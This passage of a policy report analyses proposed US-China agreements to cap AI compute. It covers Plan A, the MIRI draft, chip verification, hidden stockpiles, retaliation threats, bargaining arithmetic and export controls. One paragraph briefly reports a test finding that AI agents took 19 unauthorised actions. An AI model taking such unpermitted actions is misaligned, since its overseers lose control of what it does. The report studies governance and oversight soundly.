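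In the example of the two invented states, State B's 0.2 million hidden chips are 4.8% of its own stock but only 1.4% of the states' combined 14.2 million. Investigators could therefore trace 98.5% of all the chips and still miss every one that State B had hidden.

Epoch AI's tracing from public sources falls well short of 98.5%. Governments could do much better because they can compel companies to hand over records. But the last few per cent would include the chips that somebody had deliberately kept out of those records.

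The AI Futures Project calculated that a covert project with 1.5% of compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, according to Astral Codex Ten. The covert project could train one large model much sooner, but it would have to run many experiments to improve on it.

However, the estimate depends on how much a covert project can learn from everyone else, and Plan A requires leading companies to publish their research. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that somebody might find and publish a method for running a superhuman system on modest hardware. He wanted governments to restrict what researchers may tell each other. A defender of the plan replied that the plan already includes serious attempts to slow progress in algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether a system was safe.

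Another reader pointed out that keeping efficient new methods secret would not solve the problem between the two governments. If American and Chinese officials were stationed in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of a new method, and each could run it without the other knowing. Secrecy might still keep the method from smaller groups and delay its discovery.

### Destroying each other's compute

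The AI Futures Project calls Plan A's threat against cheating "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction, because a state that destroyed its rival's compute would expect to lose its own in return.

The aim is to make progress reversible by destroying the compute added since the agreement began. Suppose State A and State B had each added hundreds of millions of chips. If they destroyed only those, State A would return to 10 million and State B to 4.2 million. If they destroyed every chip at the monitored sites, including the original ones, State A would have none and State B would have only its 0.2 million hidden chips. State A therefore needs to keep some chips out of State B's reach, or be very confident that State B has hidden almost none.

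Like the MIRI draft, Plan A is meant to outlast any one government, but it aims to finish much sooner. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years and argues that the United States and China should get what they want from a deal within a decade or two, before it collapses. In the scenario, the two countries hand control of their most dangerous weapons to AI systems in about 2040, once they are very sure the systems are safe. If they never became that sure, they would have to keep renewing an agreement designed to be temporary.

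### The main criticisms of Plan A

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay posted with replies from one of the plan's authors, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on an AI system that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators want to allow it and American experts want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban on both sides. The critic argues that countries sign agreements partly to avoid settling disputes this way, and would be reluctant to put their economies at each other's mercy without knowing what steps would come before destruction.

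The author replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better idea. He thought that even a loose arrangement, in which governments could see each other's research and settled disputes case by case, would significantly improve on the present. The critic answered that the lack of structure might stop anyone from signing.

The MIRI draft deals with this better in one respect. If the United States and China disagree about allowing a larger training run, the existing ban stays in place. Plan A has no such default for disagreements about a new technique, so the country that wants to use it may go ahead. The two governments could fix this by agreeing to ban any new technique until both approve it. Either side could then block every new technique, but the dispute would be less likely to end in an attack on data centres.

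The same critic also doubts that either side would have a clear enough reason to destroy the other's compute. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each nuclear power knows that the other would see one. But governments would have to rely on experts to judge whether an AI system is about to become dangerous, and those experts often disagree. Each government might then expect its rival to hesitate after a real breach, or to destroy compute for some other purpose. For example, China might gain from destroying everyone's compute if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did.

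A simple calculation with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that State B starts a forbidden project. State A's experts notice four in five such projects but raise a false alarm in 5% of years without one. When they raise the alarm, the chance that it is real is

$$\frac{0.8\times0.01}{0.8\times0.01+0.05\times0.99}\approx14\%.$$

About six alarms in seven would be false, and no sensible government would wreck its own economy on that evidence. If false alarms came in only 0.1% of years, 89% of alarms would be real. Nuclear warning systems also produce false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty decided not to believe it.

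The plan's author answered other points in the exchange but not this one. A partial answer is that the plan's software would let either government stop the other's chips without damaging them. State A could halt State B's chips for a week while inspectors investigated, and restart them if the alarm was false. This would make it easier to act on weak evidence, but also easier to abuse the power, since a government might be tempted to halt a rival's chips to put pressure on it during a trade dispute.

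Surveillance is another common objection. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, optical taps at the monitored sites would let governments read the data passing through AI systems. If people used AI for most of their work, a government could read almost anything. The plan would allow up to 100,000 H100-equivalents to run without providers recording customers' requests, a further 100 million to run with partial privacy protection, and 100 billion to run with none. If all three allowances were fully used, about 99.9% of the world's compute would have no privacy protection.

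The plan's author replied that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have the best AI. He also said that the plan would still work fairly well with much more private use, and even without its ban on releasing the weights of advanced models. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares the rules on chips to those on addictive medicines, which stay cheap even though factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections. The comparison works well for registering chips but less well for the taps, because a pharmacy's records show what a patient bought, not what the patient wrote. A cap on holdings needs only registration, so two governments worried about surveillance could count chips without reading the chips' data.

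The author largely accepted the remaining objection, that China may see no need for a deal. In the scenario, China signs because it expects to fall behind. The critic put the American lead at perhaps eight months and pointed out that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other products. The author agreed that the argument for China signing would be much weaker if China caught up, or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. He added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

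Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* described the scenario as a little like a fairy tale, with leaders suddenly setting aside politics and greed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that the aim was careful analysis rather than persuasion. Larsen (2026), a co-author, wrote in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that the group still had "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy, but argued that no rival proposal had been worked through publicly in such depth. That depth is a strength, since much of the criticism was possible only because the group had written down what each side would do.

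### Whether both states would sign

A state that expects to win a race has the least reason to stop it. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead in AI under their agreement. It would do so even more openly under Plan A, because publishing research is meant to help dozens of companies around the world catch up. A state with a decisive lead would lose some of its advantage even under an agreement that only required notice of large training runs, like the one in War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, though the state behind might welcome such an agreement.

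The follower instead fears agreeing to permanent second place. If the invented states froze their stocks, State B would have about two-fifths as many chips as State A for as long as the agreement lasted, which might suit State A. A deal that does more to reassure the follower requires the leader to give up more. Plan A avoids locking in the gap by letting both countries reach the same level of AI at the same time, a result Astral Codex Ten describes as an enforced tie that favours China.

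A deal is still possible if both sides fear the race itself. Suppose the two states are competing for a prize worth 100, which they could also divide by agreement. State A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, and State B gives itself the other 20%. Both see a 10% chance that the race ends in a catastrophe that costs each of them 100. Racing is then worth

$$0.9\times80-0.1\times100=62$$

to State A and, by the same sum, 8 to State B. An agreement that gives State A at least 62 and State B at least 8 is better for both, and since these add up to only 70, there is plenty of room to bargain.

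The room for a deal shrinks if State B thinks it is catching up. If it gives itself a 50% chance, it wants at least 35, and the two states' demands add up to 97. They could still agree, but a small risk of cheating would use up the remaining 3. If both also put the chance of catastrophe at 5% instead of 10%, State A wants 71 and State B wants 42.5. These add up to more than the whole prize, so no division can satisfy both. The numbers are invented, but they show why a deal depends so much on what each government believes about its own chances and the danger.

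Scher and colleagues base their case mainly on the danger of AI. They say many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and they consider that risk unacceptable no matter who is ahead. A government that shared this view would sign even if it were ahead. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) recommends that the United States extend its lead over China, partly to gain more time and partly to have more influence in negotiations, and that it develop verification technology for countries that distrust each other. The two policies are compatible up to a point. A larger lead gives China more reason to negotiate, but gives the United States less reason to accept equal terms.

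### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

Chinese leaders have spoken about the risk of losing control of AI. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He also asked for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, has said that the two countries should check their brakes before setting off. MIRI collected such statements to show that an agreement is possible, so its selection probably leans hopeful.

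*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) begins with a report by Britain's AI Security Institute on 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during tests. Dong Ting, who teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes that the tests caused no known harm but showed how hard it is to control increasingly capable systems. The agents ran on models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI. Chinese officials may well see American companies as the ones that most need to prove their safety, so they would want inspections to cover the United States at least as thoroughly as China.

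Dong also contributed to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection of five essays from the same university by Xiao, Sun and colleagues. Xiao Qian's essay is called "AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters", and Sun Chenghao writes about how the two countries could expand their cooperation. The other essays compare the two countries' paths towards human-level AI and discuss military uses and disinformation. None of the five is mainly about limiting chips, so Chinese scholars who favour cooperation on safety may still need persuading that it should include a compute cap.

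There is also a good deal of suspicion. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Chinese state media accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade, and that some earlier talks turned into "energetic airings of grievances". In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls reminding a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had taken years to build nuclear cooperation. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." The reply is a reasonable warning against presenting Cold War treaties to China as an obvious model, though one remark may not reflect national policy.

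The most concrete joint work so far is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), which the Safe AI Forum published in November. Its twelve authors include Western researchers and Chinese scholars such as Lu Chuanying, who also contributed to the Tsinghua collection. They examine how governments could turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims, and discuss three ways to do so, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Inspectors' visits would count as oversight, a cryptographic record of a training run could serve as proof, and power meters or network taps would be infrastructure.

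Shih and colleagues present these approaches as complementary, and say that some are more mature than others. They call for research that both countries can trust, along with testing and discussions with public authorities and companies. Their proposal is much less ambitious than the MIRI draft or Plan A, but has the advantage that people from both countries wrote it together. It also suits some kinds of limit better than others. Inspectors could use records and instruments to check that no training run at a site used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but no instrument at a known site could confirm the equally specific claim that State B has no other chips.

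### Using trade and chip controls as pressure

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published in October 2026, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept an agreement to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They recommend that the United States be prepared to bring China into a mutual deal by threatening to throttle trade. Their proposal came after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development.

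In the invented bargaining example, suppose that throttling trade would reduce State B's payoff by 20 and State A's by 10. In the case where no deal was possible, this threat lowers State B's minimum from 42.5 to 22.5 and State A's from 71 to 61. The minimums now total 83.5, so an agreement is possible again. The threat works here because it makes the race worse for both sides, without making the deal itself better.

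State B has to believe the threat, however. If State B refused to sign, State A would lose 10 by carrying out the threat, so it might prefer not to. China could also retaliate, since it leads the world in rare earths and most other metals, which American industry needs. And a government that signed under pressure would have a reason to cheat or leave once the pressure eased. Salib's threat would therefore be more useful if the United States could renew it after a breach. It would also have to come with terms that gave China a real chance of equality, because a threat alone does not remove the objection to permanent second place.

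Controls on chips are a more direct form of pressure. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026 by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, compares two American policies. Under one, President Trump makes deals that let Chinese companies rent compute through the big American cloud companies. Under the other, the United States stops smuggling, restricts remote access and withdraws licences for the H200. The table shows how many times larger installed American compute would be in 2030 than all the compute available to Chinese firms under each policy.

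| American policy | If China's chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls would therefore make the gap 3.4 times as large if China's factories did badly, but only about 1.7 times as large if they did well. This matters for negotiations because the two governments may expect different results, and China knows more about its own factories than the United States does. If China expects them to succeed, it may see little reason to make concessions to escape controls it will soon outgrow. American officials who expect the factories to fail would think China was bluffing.

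The difference would also affect how deep a cut the United States could risk. Suppose a state hides chips equal to 5% of its declared stock. If its rival has three times that declared stock, the state moves ahead once both have destroyed more than 97.5% of what they declared. If the rival has 17 times as much, the state moves ahead only after a cut of about 99.7%. For any given cut, though, the hidden chips would put the state's total above what the rival expected by the same percentage, so a larger lead does not help if the main fear is a dangerous model rather than losing the race.

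Rhodium Group considers a muddle between the two policies most likely. One reason is fear of Chinese retaliation, and another is that American officials and companies disagree about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Some believe it could soon give the leader a decisive advantage. If it is also dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. Others, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, see it as another step in normal progress and argue that strict controls would only speed up China's efforts to do without American chips.

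Under either policy, the firm says, the United States first has to stop smuggling and unregulated remote access. This would also help a later agreement, because smuggled and rented chips account for most of the uncertainty in public estimates of China's compute. The November US rule on rented chips is a start. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule counts the combined capacity of linked data centres, so a provider can't stay under the limit by splitting one customer's work between several buildings. A per-site cap could use the same definition. ChinaTalk estimates that the rule could add six months to the American lead, but only if the Commerce Department enforces it.

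Strict controls would also make verification harder. They would push China to make more of its own chips, and American officials know much less about Chinese factories than about Nvidia's sales. The United States might end up with a larger lead but a worse estimate of how many chips China had. It would need access to those factories before agreeing to a deep percentage cut, and China would have little reason to allow it while the controls were in force.

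### What each proposal needs to know

The proposals differ greatly in what knowledge of total holdings they require. The last column shows how each would apply to the invented State B, which declares 4 million H100-equivalents and hides another 0.2 million.

| Proposal | What it needs to know about total holdings | What State B's hidden chips would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs and risky research (Scher and colleagues) | No exact total, but a very low upper limit on hidden chips | Reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in three and a half hours |
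| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | The location of nearly all existing chips, and a full count of new ones | Stay hidden even if investigators traced 98.5% of both states' chips |
| Notice of large training runs (War on the Rocks) | No total for declared sites, but an upper limit on chips elsewhere | Allow a large run without notice |
| Threat to throttle trade (Salib) | Nothing to make the threat; afterwards, whatever the resulting deal requires | Remain after State B had signed, unless the deal included a search for them |
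| Checkable claims about AI (Shih and colleagues) | Nothing for claims about one site; an upper limit on hidden chips for claims about a whole country | Leave every claim about declared sites true |
| Strict export controls (Rhodium Group) | An estimate of the rival's total, to judge the size of the lead | Reduce State A's apparent lead from 2.5 times to about 2.4 times |
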